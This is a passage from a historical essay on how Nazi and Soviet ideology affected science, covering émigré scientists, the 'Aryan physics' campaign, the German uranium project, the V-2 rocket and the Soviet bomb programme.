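Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) traced where 126 displaced physicists first settled. Thirty-six went to Britain and 30 to the United States, and many of them later worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. The others scattered widely. Turkey recruited astronomers and physicists for its new universities. The quantum chemist Hans Hellmann went to the Soviet Union, which executed him four years later in the Great Purge.

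Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues collected biographies of all academics of Jewish origin in Germany for *Persecution and Escape* (2023) and found that 94 per cent escaped the Holocaust, a higher share than in the Jewish population in general. Having colleagues who had already emigrated helped academics get out. On average, an academic had about eleven Jewish colleagues who had worked on the same subject in the same city between 1929 and 1933 and had emigrated by the start of 1935. Ten more such colleagues raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by five percentage points.

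People with many contacts may simply be more employable, but the exemptions in the 1933 law offer a way to check this. Whether a colleague lost his job in 1933 or in 1935 could depend on whether he had served at the front, which has little to do with anybody else's talent. The estimate hardly changed under this check. The mathematician Richard Courant is an example of how contacts helped. After leaving Göttingen for Cambridge and then New York, he found his younger colleague Fritz John a temporary place in Cambridge, then helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York University.

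These networks also affected where academics went. Those whose colleagues had gone early to Britain or the United States were more likely to go there themselves and less likely to go anywhere else. The emigrants were therefore concentrated in two countries that would soon be at war with Germany.

The gain to American industry is easiest to measure in chemistry, where inventors patent much of their work. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) finds that 93 of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria lost their posts, and that 26 of those 93 went on to work in the United States. It compares 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 in which only other German or Austrian academic chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

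The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway, so the researchers used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to consider the American market. This raised the estimate to 71 per cent. The researchers think the original estimate was too low because British universities often took the most prominent exiles and American antisemitism kept others out of promising work. The chemical firm Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

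Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, and most of those had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. This fits Waldinger's finding that losing famous colleagues hurt beginners in Germany but not established professors. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate shrinks most when the analysis allows each class its own pre-1933 trend, and because only 13 of the émigrés held any American patents. The study measures what America gained, which may differ from what Germany lost.

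### The campaign for an "Aryan" physics

The attack on theories came from physicists. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had won Nobel Prizes in 1905 and 1919 for experimental work. They disliked the growing importance of mathematical theory and Einstein's fame, and both publicly supported Hitler as early as 1924, when he was in prison after a failed coup. In 1936 Lenard began publishing a textbook called *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), which opens by claiming that race determines science, as it does everything else people create. Merton thought such open attacks on universalism were rare. In Lenard's view, Aryans learned about nature by observing it, while Jews spun abstract theories. The main targets were relativity and the more mathematical parts of quantum theory.

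The new government put Stark in charge of the national institute for physical standards in 1933 and the main research funding agency in 1934, though he lost the funding agency in 1936. He and Lenard also had a chance to influence who taught theoretical physics when Arnold Sommerfeld, who had made Munich one of the world's best schools in the field, reached retirement age in 1935. The faculty wanted to replace him with his former student Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics who was not Jewish.

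In July 1937 the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* attacked Heisenberg as a "white Jew", meaning an Aryan who thought like a Jew, and Stark added a signed comment in support. This was dangerous because the SS controlled the police and the concentration camps. Heisenberg wrote to the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, asking him either to endorse the attack or to stop it. Heisenberg's mother, who knew the Himmler family, passed the letter to Himmler's mother. The SS investigated Heisenberg for about a year, and Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading aerodynamicist, spoke up for him. In July 1938 Himmler cleared him and forbade further attacks. He told his deputy Reinhard Heydrich that Heisenberg was too valuable to Germany to lose or silence, and he advised Heisenberg to compartmentalise, keeping the results of research separate from the person and politics of the researcher.

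Even so, Heisenberg did not get the chair. It went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who rejected relativity and was not a theoretical physicist in the modern sense. This was the movement's greatest success, but its opponents organised soon afterwards. At a debate in Munich in November 1940, Lenard's and Stark's followers had to accept that special relativity and quantum mechanics were established parts of physics. In January 1942 Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who led the German Physical Society, complained to the education ministry that German physics was falling behind American physics and that the attacks on theory were partly to blame. Heisenberg received a senior post in Berlin the same year. A second meeting, in the Tyrol in November 1942, confirmed the outcome of the first, and physicists could teach relativity provided they played down Einstein's part in it.

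### How far the doctrine reached

Gordin and colleagues conclude that Aryan physics was neither typical of science under the Nazis nor very successful. Similar movements in mathematics, chemistry and psychology also failed to take over their fields. They argue that this was because the rulers wanted useful results. Prandtl could offer wind tunnels and Heisenberg the prospect of nuclear weapons, but Lenard and Stark had little that an army could use. Leading Nazis' contempt for intellectuals did not help the movement either, since officials who thought physics was a waste of time saw no use for an Aryan version. When the authorities vetted scientists politically, they looked at ancestry, party membership and attendance at indoctrination camps, and paid little attention to the content of their research.

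This seems right about physics as a whole, although Munich is an exception. A student who arrived there in 1940 to study theoretical physics would, for doctrinal reasons, have had a much worse teacher than one who arrived in 1930. It is hard to say how many talented students chose another subject because powerful people were calling theoretical physics Jewish. Gordin and colleagues mention Mark Walker's argument that the fight strengthened some physicists by forcing them to find patrons in the government, but it also pushed scientists to make themselves useful to a murderous regime.

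The Nazi regime largely left the doctrine about physics to a few enthusiasts, but it enforced a false doctrine about race. Some researchers in medicine, anthropology and human biology willingly followed the racial doctrine and helped to run the programmes of forced sterilisation and murder. They never provided the scientific proof of Aryan superiority that the regime wanted. When the government defined a Jew in law in 1935, it relied on the religion of a person's grandparents because no biological test existed.

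Gordin and colleagues think the regime's worst failure in science policy was in training the next generation. The regime politicised schools and universities, youth organisations took up students' time, and students then went into the army. Nazi policy only partly explains the decline in student numbers, which had been falling since 1931 because of graduate unemployment and the low birth rate during the First World War. When the government limited new enrolments to 15,000 in the summer of 1934, fewer than 12,000 students enrolled.

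### Which harm was larger

The expulsions did much more damage to physics, chemistry and mathematics than the "Deutsche Physik" campaign did. They removed roughly one scientist in seven and a far larger share of the best, left departments weaker for decades, and helped Germany's future enemies. The campaign spoiled one important professorship and wasted some good physicists' time, but it did not stop them from using relativity or quantum mechanics.

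This fits poorly with the idea of an epistemic penalty, because German physicists mostly did not reject the evidence. The expulsions do not fit it well either. Most of the officials who carried out the 1933 law seem not to have been thinking about science at all, and a better understanding of physics would not have changed their minds about who should hold a state job. The Nazis did ignore plenty of evidence that Jewish scientists were good at science, but only a few ideologues denied that they were. Hatred of outsiders therefore did more damage than certainty did.

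The two kinds of damage also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Himmler could protect relativity with a letter, and Soviet universities could slowly resume teaching genetics once the party allowed it. The end of Nazi rule in 1945 removed the racial doctrine from German universities, but the departments that had lost scientists were still behind 35 years later.

The damage a regime's hatred does to its science also depends on whom it hates. Wartime Japan was fiercely nationalist, but it had no comparable purge of its scientists. Nearly all of them were Japanese, and Gordin and colleagues note that even the few prominent Koreans kept their university posts, because Japan was so short of trained people. Germany lost so much because Jews, the group the Nazis most wanted to exclude, made up less than one per cent of the population but a large part of the scientific elite. An equally fanatical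 regime that targeted few of its own scientists could avoid most of that loss.

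## Nazi Germany's uranium project and its V-2 rocket

Historians of Nazi Germany's uranium project mostly attribute its failure to causes such as scarce materials and an army that did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Many people believe instead that expelling Jewish physicists kept Hitler from getting the atomic bomb. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Unpopular Essays* (1950, quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes 366*) that Germany would probably have been first with the bomb but for Hitler's hatred of Jews, a stronger claim than any in his 1948 essay. David Althaus and his co-authors, who revived Russell's argument in connection with AI, propose a different ideological cause. They write in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that the project failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics", meaning relativity and quantum mechanics.

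### What a reactor does

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus may split, a process called fission. This releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which may split other nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. A chain reaction is difficult to sustain in natural uranium because 99.3 per cent of it is uranium 238, which tends to absorb fast neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium 235, which splits easily. One solution is to raise the share of uranium 235, which is called enrichment. This is slow and expensive because the two kinds are chemically identical.

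The other solution is to slow the neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium 235. A reactor does this by surrounding lumps of natural uranium with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, compares the effect to enriching the uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, works well, and so does graphite if it is pure enough.

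A reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but some of its uranium 238 turns into plutonium, which can replace uranium 235 in a bomb. So in 1940 a government that wanted a bomb could either enrich uranium or build a reactor to make plutonium. The United States eventually did both.

### The Uranium Club

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered fission in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half the size of uranium. Lise Meitner, the physicist who had worked with them for years, was already in exile when she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman, 2020), her Austrian citizenship had protected her until Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and she then had to cross the border illegally because Himmler did not want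 famous Jews to speak freely abroad.

In April 1939 two groups of German scientists separately told the government what fission might make possible. A physicist at Göttingen wrote to the education ministry, which passed the matter to Abraham Esau, head of the national bureau of standards. The Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the war ministry about using fission in explosives. When war began in September, Army Ordnance, which developed the army's weapons, ordered Esau to stop and took his uranium. Its own physicist, Kurt Diebner, then organised the group that became known as the Uranium Club and recruited Werner Heisenberg to work out the theory. The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, whose Dutch director left for America.

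By the end of 1939 Heisenberg had concluded that a reactor might be possible and that pure uranium 235 would be a powerful explosive. In the summer of 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker realised that a reactor could also produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium, and in 1941 he applied for a patent on making it that way. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, he based this on publications from Britain, Denmark, France and the United States. The Uranium Club's scientists used their enemies' discoveries whenever they could get them, whereas Russell had argued that fanatics fall behind because they won't accept such discoveries.

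### The graphite question

The project needed a moderator, and according to a popular story it chose the wrong one because of a botched experiment. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how far neutrons diffuse through graphite before being absorbed. In the usual version, which Reed tells, Bothe got about 35 centimetres instead of about 50, so the Germans gave up on graphite and came to depend on heavy water from Norway. After the war Heisenberg also blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement.

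Park, Herzele and Koeth re-examined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer for *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2025). They found that Bothe had measured his graphite fairly accurately but had misjudged why it absorbed so many neutrons. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron.

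| Material | Bothe, 1941 | Bothe, 1944 | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The German graphite he tested | 9.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Bothe's graphite, made by Siemens, contained about seven parts per million of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. To find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. But much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, and nobody fully understood how until the 1950s. Bothe therefore attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. Air gaps cannot have mattered much, since even one per cent of air would have more than doubled his result.

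The older accounts conflict with the new study mainly because they compare two different materials. Thirty-five centimetres is about right for the Siemens graphite, while fifty is roughly what Park and colleagues' figures imply for the best American graphite, which had much less boron. Even with the corrected figure, the Siemens graphite was barely usable. Another member of the project had calculated that no reactor could work if the moderator's absorption exceeded 7.8 millibarns, and a reactor made with Siemens graphite would have had to be impractically large.

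Bothe also made the avoidable mistake of using too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Heisenberg had used the same value, which came from a 1935 measurement at Columbia University in New York, so this error came from trusting an American result.

The Americans nearly reached the same conclusion about graphite. Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré at Columbia, burned some graphite in the same month as Bothe and also found less than half the boron he expected. His Hungarian colleague Leo Szilard suspected that the boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, a graphite company that had analysed a sample for him, told him this was unlikely. In Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in the Siemens graphite a few months later. Physicists in both countries therefore had much the same evidence, and someone in each country had correctly guessed that the burning tests missed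 some of the boron.

The Americans were luckier with their materials. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned that an oil company in Pennsylvania made unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for good graphite. The government gave graphite for the project the highest wartime priority, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Siemens had used imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, when the imports stopped. It then increasingly had to use coke made from coal, which German steelworks also needed badly.

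Park and colleagues conclude that giving up graphite was rational. The German army's review of February 1942 supports them, because it acknowledged the boron and described producing purer carbon as practically impossible. But Bothe's conclusion that carbon itself was to blame may still have done some harm, because it left little reason to look for purer graphite. Hanle wrote in 1942 that more work would probably be worthwhile only if anyone was still considering carbon. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think he meant graphite that Siemens had heated to a higher temperature, which would have removed other impurities but left the boron.

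Heavy water was also a sensible choice at the time. PBS points out that the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway seemed able to supply enough for the early experiments quite cheaply.

### The decision not to build a bomb

Until late 1941 the German army kept winning, and its leaders saw little need for a new kind of weapon. Then the Soviet Union counterattacked outside Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance asked the scientists when they could deliver something useful. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army decided to reduce its funding and hand the project to the civilian Reich Research Council, though Diebner's group carried on. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large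 scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker for a large experimental reactor, but no industrial effort.

The American government made the opposite decision in the same months. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that bombs could be available in three or four years for 80 to 130 million dollars. The time estimate was about right, but the project cost nearly two billion dollars, and the government committed to it partly because its advisers had underestimated the cost.

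Heisenberg's advice was better than his critics sometimes admit. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months after that report, and Germany had surrendered three months before the bombing. A German project that started at the same time as the American one and went as fast would have finished too late. Germany would have had a chance only if it had made a huge commitment in 1940, when it thought it was about to win the war without a bomb.

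The American project was soon far larger than the German one, and it moved on to building factories while the Germans kept doing physics experiments. The usual estimates are that Germany spent about a thousandth of what the United States did and had fewer than a hundred scientists on the project, many of them part-time. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Fermi's first reactor contained about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, whereas an experiment in Leipzig in May 1942 used three-quarters of a ton of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. The difference in the number of experiments was much smaller. Reed counts about 60 American reactors and test assemblies between 1939 and 1946, and about 20 German ones.

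### Haigerloch and Farm Hall

After 1942 the German physicists mostly tried to build a working reactor. Bombing drove part of the Berlin institute to south-western Germany in 1943, and the rest of the reactor group had to leave Berlin at the end of January 1945, just as it was preparing its largest experiment. The group rebuilt the reactor in a wine cellar cut into a cliff at Haigerloch, with cubes of uranium in a tank of heavy water. The reactor came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but did not reach one, and American troops captured it on 23 April.

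A German reactor might have been dangerous if it had worked. The German designs had no control rods, because Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle at about 800°C by itself. Reed explains that this was a serious mistake, and that a reactor might have melted even at that temperature. Fermi had built several independent safety systems into his reactor.

The British held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Von Weizsäcker soon suggested that the German scientists had not built one because they had not wanted to, on principle, and Hahn replied that he did not believe that. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker examines how this conversation grew into a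 legend. In a review of the book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) writes that the prisoners began to concoct the story at Farm Hall.

### How much reluctance and error mattered

Almost nobody who has studied the evidence now believes that the physicists deliberately held back. Even Gottstein, who worked in Heisenberg's institute after the war and defends him warmly, says in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts* (2016) that neither sabotage nor moral scruples stopped the project. He writes that Heisenberg was relieved that the practical difficulties spared him a decision. In a letter of October 1941, Heisenberg dismissed large-scale atomic destruction as fantasy for the time being, which suggests that he did think a bomb was far off. Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (2024), another review of Walker's book, adds that talking up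 a possible weapon kept the project funded and young scientists out of the army.

The physicists also knew that their reactor could lead to a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scientific blinders* (2019) reports Diebner's estimate that a reactor could yield enough plutonium for one within two years. According to PBS, Diebner's group tested a small device meant to produce nuclear reactions in the last months of the war, though it is unclear whether it did.

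Historians still disagree about why Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr, his former mentor, in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Gottstein believes Heisenberg wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build atomic weapons. Walker thinks he wanted to exaggerate German progress and persuade the Allies to give up. Neither explanation involves Heisenberg sabotaging the German project.

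Another theory is that Heisenberg thought a bomb impossible because he overestimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium 235 that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He made contradictory statements about it at Farm Hall, and Gottstein says he never calculated a precise value during the war. Walker argues that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed disagrees in his review, because British and American reports from 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with the critical mass and many of the engineering problems. Reed seems right that the Germans were behind, but the obstacle Heisenberg described to Speer was the lack of any enrichment method, which a correct calculation would not have removed. Still, if the Germans had been sure that a small amount of uranium 235 was enough, they might have pressed harder for money to develop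 an enrichment method.

### Sabotage, scarcity and rivalry

Norwegian resistance fighters and Allied bombers eventually stopped the heavy-water supply, and by then Germany could not start producing its own. The shortage may well explain why the Germans never finished a reactor, but not why they had no bomb programme, since the army had made its decision before the worst of the sabotage and bombing.

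Rivalry between groups also slowed the reactor work. Heisenberg's and Diebner's teams worked separately until very near the end, although there was only enough heavy water for one or two large experiments at a time. The officials in charge kept changing. Even under a dictatorship, several powerful offices competed to give orders to a few dozen physicists, and none cared very much about the result. The American programme was also slow and poorly funded until 1941, and became well organised after Roosevelt backed it, so some of the German disorder probably resulted from low priority.

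Low priority and scarce materials account for most of the difference between the two programmes. The scarcity contributed to the low priority, because a country short of coke, steel and labour had good reason not to use them on a weapon that would not be ready until the late 1940s. Ideology did contribute to the scarcity. Hitler chose to invade the Soviet Union, and Russell argued in "Why Fanaticism Brings Defeat" that more rational rulers would have won the war by not doing so. But counting every shortage caused by the war as an effect of fanaticism would mean blaming fanaticism for almost everything that went wrong in Germany after 1941, which explains very little about physics.

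### Testing the two ideological explanations

The explanation by Althaus and his co-authors is mostly wrong. The Uranium Club's calculations of how nuclei absorb neutrons depended on quantum mechanics, and the energy that fission releases follows from Einstein's E = mc². Himmler had cleared Heisenberg in July 1938, five months before the discovery of fission, so the worst of the campaign against him was over before the project began. Reed does conclude in his review that politics, ideology and animosities prevented a technically better programme, but he adds that the chance of a bomb was always remote.

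Russell's claim about the lost physicists is better supported. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from Berlin, wrote a memorandum in Birmingham on how a uranium bomb might work. It led to a British committee whose report of July 1941 did more than anything else that summer to push the American government into action. Franz Simon, another exile, devised a method of separating uranium 235. German officials never received a comparable report, but they might have if these physicists had still been working in Germany. The German army could then have made a serious attempt to build a bomb.

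Germany would still have needed enrichment plants or large reactors, the materials to build them and several years without bombing. Britain had the memorandum and many of the exiles but still could not build the bomb alone during the war. Russell was therefore much too confident in saying "probably". The expulsions seem to have done more to help the Allies get a bomb than to stop Germany from getting one, partly because Szilard and other exiles warned the American government that Hitler might get there first.

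### The V-2 rocket

Army Ordnance also ran Germany's rocket programme, so the same office under the same dictator made opposite decisions about two new weapons. It had begun funding rocket research before Hitler took power, and in October 1942 its engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, successfully launched the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. No other country had a comparable weapon. After the war, the Americans and the Soviets both used captured rockets and engineers to start their own missile programmes.

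The V-2 shows that a fanatical regime can lead the world in a difficult technology. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge it as a counterexample, but it is an imperfect test of their argument because Nazi doctrine did not oppose rockets, and no leading physicist denounced liquid-fuel engines as Jewish. The engineers also had a definite target and an army willing to pay for many failed tests, so Michael Polanyi's objections to central planning applied less to them than to scientists exploring an unknown field.

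According to PBS, Germany's investment in its rockets was on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Other estimates put the cost nearer a quarter of the Manhattan Project's, which was still a comparable burden for a smaller economy. Either way, Germany could afford one enormous weapons project, which weakens the idea that it was too poor to attempt a bomb. It chose the rocket because its engineers had been developing rockets for years, whereas nobody had yet built an atomic bomb.

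Concentration camp prisoners built most of the V-2s, largely in tunnels under the Harz mountains. Thousands died of hunger, disease, exhaustion and beatings, and the guards hanged others for alleged sabotage. From September 1944 Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s, mainly at London and Antwerp, and killed several thousand people. Historians generally think that more people died making the rocket than in the attacks.

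The V-2 nevertheless had little effect on the war. Each one carried about a tonne of explosive and could hit a large city but not a particular factory in it. All 3,000 together delivered roughly what Allied bombers could drop in one very large raid, and the bombers could be reused. The engineers had done what the army asked, so the failure was strategic. A missile that inaccurate would have been decisive only with a nuclear warhead, and the first atomic bombs weighed more than four times what a V-2 could carry.

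Ideology probably made the strategy worse. The V stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation, and Hitler hoped that terror would break British morale after the bombing of 1940 had failed to. Fanatics were not alone in this hope, as British commanders expected much the same from bombing German cities. But the rocket programme, unlike British bomber production, worked thousands of prisoners to death. Its use of prisoners, whom it treated as expendable, helped keep an ineffective weapon in production until the last weeks of the war.

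## The Soviet atomic bomb under Stalin and Beria

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, although the war had killed 27 million of its people. It was also poorer after the war than Germany had been when the German army gave up on such a weapon. But it had three advantages over the German project: it was no longer at war, it knew that a bomb would work, and its spies had supplied a design. Stalin's government was at least as dogmatic as Hitler's. Earlier in 1949, its officials had spent three months preparing a physics conference, which some of them wanted to model on the session that had doomed Soviet genetics.

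### Physicists and spies

Soviet nuclear physics was already good in 1940. Most of the people who later led the bomb project, including Igor Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton, came from Abram Ioffe's institute in Leningrad. In 1939 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated how a chain reaction might proceed, and in 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Kurchatov and three colleagues proposed a research programme on chain reactions that August, but the German invasion of 1941 interrupted the work.

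Information from Britain revived Soviet work on uranium. An important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled from the Nazis, joined the British project and begun passing its secrets to Moscow in 1941. Hitler's persecution of his opponents therefore helped Stalin's physicists as well as America's. In September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed an order to resume the work. According to The New York Review of Books, Ioffe declined to lead the project because of his age, and Kurchatov got the job because he impressed Stalin and the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, more than a better-known rival did. Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2 opened in Moscow in April 1943.

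Kurchatov could read the spies' reports but could not tell his colleagues about them. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Corporation (1995), he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let other physicists investigate them independently. In 1943 Kurchatov wrote to a deputy prime minister that the intelligence was of "enormous, invaluable importance". After learning that Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had worked, he decided to concentrate on plutonium.

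Beria was less impressed, because he distrusted scientists and feared that the British had planted the reports to mislead him. Carnegie Corporation notes that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test their first bomb. This was information distortion in reverse, since the reports were true but the leader did not trust them. The error came more from a police chief's suspicion than from Marxism, and the delay probably made little difference because the country had almost no uranium.

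### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government put Beria in charge of a Special Committee for atomic energy. Physics Today (1996) reported that speakers at a later conference of project veterans thought Stalin had not understood the weapon's importance until Hiroshima. Chernyshev (2025), a member of the Russian weapons centre whose review is openly patriotic but has many useful figures, says the committee bypassed ordinary bureaucracy. Stalin signed its decisions as government orders within about a week. Engineers began building factories before the experimental plants had produced reliable data, and heavy government spending on trial and error made up for some of what they did not know.

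The main obstacle was a shortage of uranium. Soviet mines produced about two tons of uranium concentrate in 1944 and seven in 1945. In May 1945 a search party that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium in Germany. Kurchatov later told him that the find had brought the start of a reactor forward by several years, though in other versions of the story it saved about one year. About 73 per cent of the natural uranium the project had accumulated by 1949 came from abroad, mainly from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Nikolaus Riehl, a Russian-born German chemist, helped to turn uranium into pure metal. In all, about 250 German specialists worked on the Soviet project.

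The physicists also needed graphite pure enough for a reactor, which the Germans had failed to get. They needed 500 tons with no more than five parts per million of boron, and their supplier reduced the boron to between 1.2 and 1.7. The Siemens graphite that Walther Bothe tested in 1941 had contained about seven. On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov's reactor, F-1, sustained a chain reaction with 420 tons of graphite and about 48 tons of uranium and uranium dioxide, close to the quantities in Fermi's reactor. According to PBS, Beria watched an instrument's needle go off the scale and asked, "Is that all?" He wanted to go up to the reactor, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov said it was too dangerous.

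A much larger reactor in the Urals began making plutonium in June 1948. Chernyshev says that 45,000 people worked on building the plant. Many were prisoners, since Beria could draw on the millions in the labour camps. Hundreds of the workers who operated the plant, half of them girls and young women, received radiation doses of around 1,000 roentgens. Even half that dose, absorbed at once, kills about half of people without treatment. The project could go faster because the government accepted injuries that would have caused a scandal elsewhere, but a ruthless autocracy with no doctrine could have done the same.

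The plant finished the plutonium parts for the first bomb in August 1949, the month of the test. PBS repeats a story that Beria gave the highest honours to the people he would have shot if the bomb had failed, and lesser ones to those he would have imprisoned. People on the project had reason to be afraid. Yet the original plan had called for a test in 1947, and Chernyshev says no harsh punishments followed when the deadline slipped. Beria seems to have tolerated delays that the scientists could explain.

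### How much time espionage saved

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. From there he and David Greenglass, a machinist, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Hargittai says that the Soviet scientists received tasks without learning where the solutions had come from and were frustrated that they could not use their own ideas.

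Most estimates of the time the Soviet Union saved by having intelligence about the American bomb fall between one and three years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months at least. Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history, thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. In September 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which suggests a saving of about two years. That comparison is imperfect, because the designers had learned from copying the American bomb but had also spent years on the copy that they could have spent on their own design.

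One reason to prefer the lower estimates of the time espionage saved is that the plutonium was ready only weeks before the test, so finishing the design sooner would not have brought the test forward much. Chernyshev similarly argues that an earlier government decision to start the project would hardly have helped without uranium. Espionage saved time mainly if the design would otherwise have been finished after the plutonium, or if it helped Kurchatov avoid failures in production.

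Some of the most useful information was public, beginning with the news from Hiroshima. The United States also published an official account of its project in 1945, and the Soviet government printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

### The hydrogen bomb

Soviet physicists depended less on spies for the hydrogen bomb, which gets energy from fusing light nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones, than for the atomic bomb. Andrei Sakharov, a young theorist at Sergei Vavilov's physics institute, proposed surrounding an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. According to Sakharov.space, Beria personally offered him a place in the secret weapons bureau, Sakharov could not refuse, and in 1950 he moved to the closed town of Sarov. The project tested his design, known as the "layer cake", on 12 August 1953.

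Most of this bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, and it could not be scaled up very far. On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a bomb without this limit, which used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress a separate fusion stage. The Americans had tested the same principle three years earlier in a device the size of a building. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about hydrogen bombs, but British police arrested him in 1950, before the Americans found a design that worked. Historians disagree about how much his material, or analysis of fallout from American tests, helped the Soviet team. Most think the team worked out the decisive idea largely by itself, though it again knew that the Americans had already succeeded.

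The Soviet programme clearly caught up. The United States exploded a bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the Soviet Union did so four years after that. The Soviet Union was not first with either the fission bomb or the hydrogen bomb, although the layer cake used a solid fusion fuel that the Americans did not test until 1954. Whether it kept pace depends on the measure. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, while the United States had made about 950 kilograms and had 235 bombs. The gap in design had narrowed to about three years by 1955. The programme shows that a dogmatic state could keep pace in one field to which it gave its best physicists and nearly unlimited money, but it is little evidence of how the fields that lost those physicists fared.

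The hydrogen bomb is harder to reconcile with Michael Polanyi's argument against central planning than the copied atomic bomb is. Beria's organisation directed that work too, but the theorists in the secret town of Sarov could argue with one another about unsolved problems, so they had some of the free exchange that Polanyi favoured.

### The physics conference of March 1949

The bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, and Soviet philosophers had been attacking interpretations of both since the 1920s. They relied on *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909), in which Lenin accused some physicists of "physical idealism", meaning that they denied that an objective world exists outside the mind. Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics was an easy target because it ties what physicists can say about a particle to how they measure it. In April 1948 the philosopher Alexander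 Maksimov wrote in a literary newspaper that Bohr's philosophy belonged on the rubbish heap. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, points out that Maksimov's main target was relativity and that he did not want to discard quantum mechanics itself.

The conference grew at least as much out of a quarrel over jobs. Members of the institutes of Ioffe, Pyotr Kapitsa and Sergei Vavilov controlled physics in the Academy of Sciences. Physicists at Moscow University resented their hold on journals, money and privileges, and the academicians replied that the university protected bad science. In 1944 the university's physics department refused to give Igor Tamm, a leading theorist, the chair he had held before the war. According to Kojevnikov, who worked from party and academy archives, the university physicists saw a chance to attack after the August session of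 1948.

In November 1948 Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Vavilov, the president of the Academy, drafted a letter asking the party leadership for permission to hold a conference on the failure to criticise idealism in physics teaching. In its first draft, the ministry had included only its own institutions. Vavilov added the Academy's physicists, probably because Lysenko had won by holding a meeting that the Academy did not control. The party's Secretariat, which handled the Central Committee's routine decisions, scheduled the conference for 21–26 March 1949.

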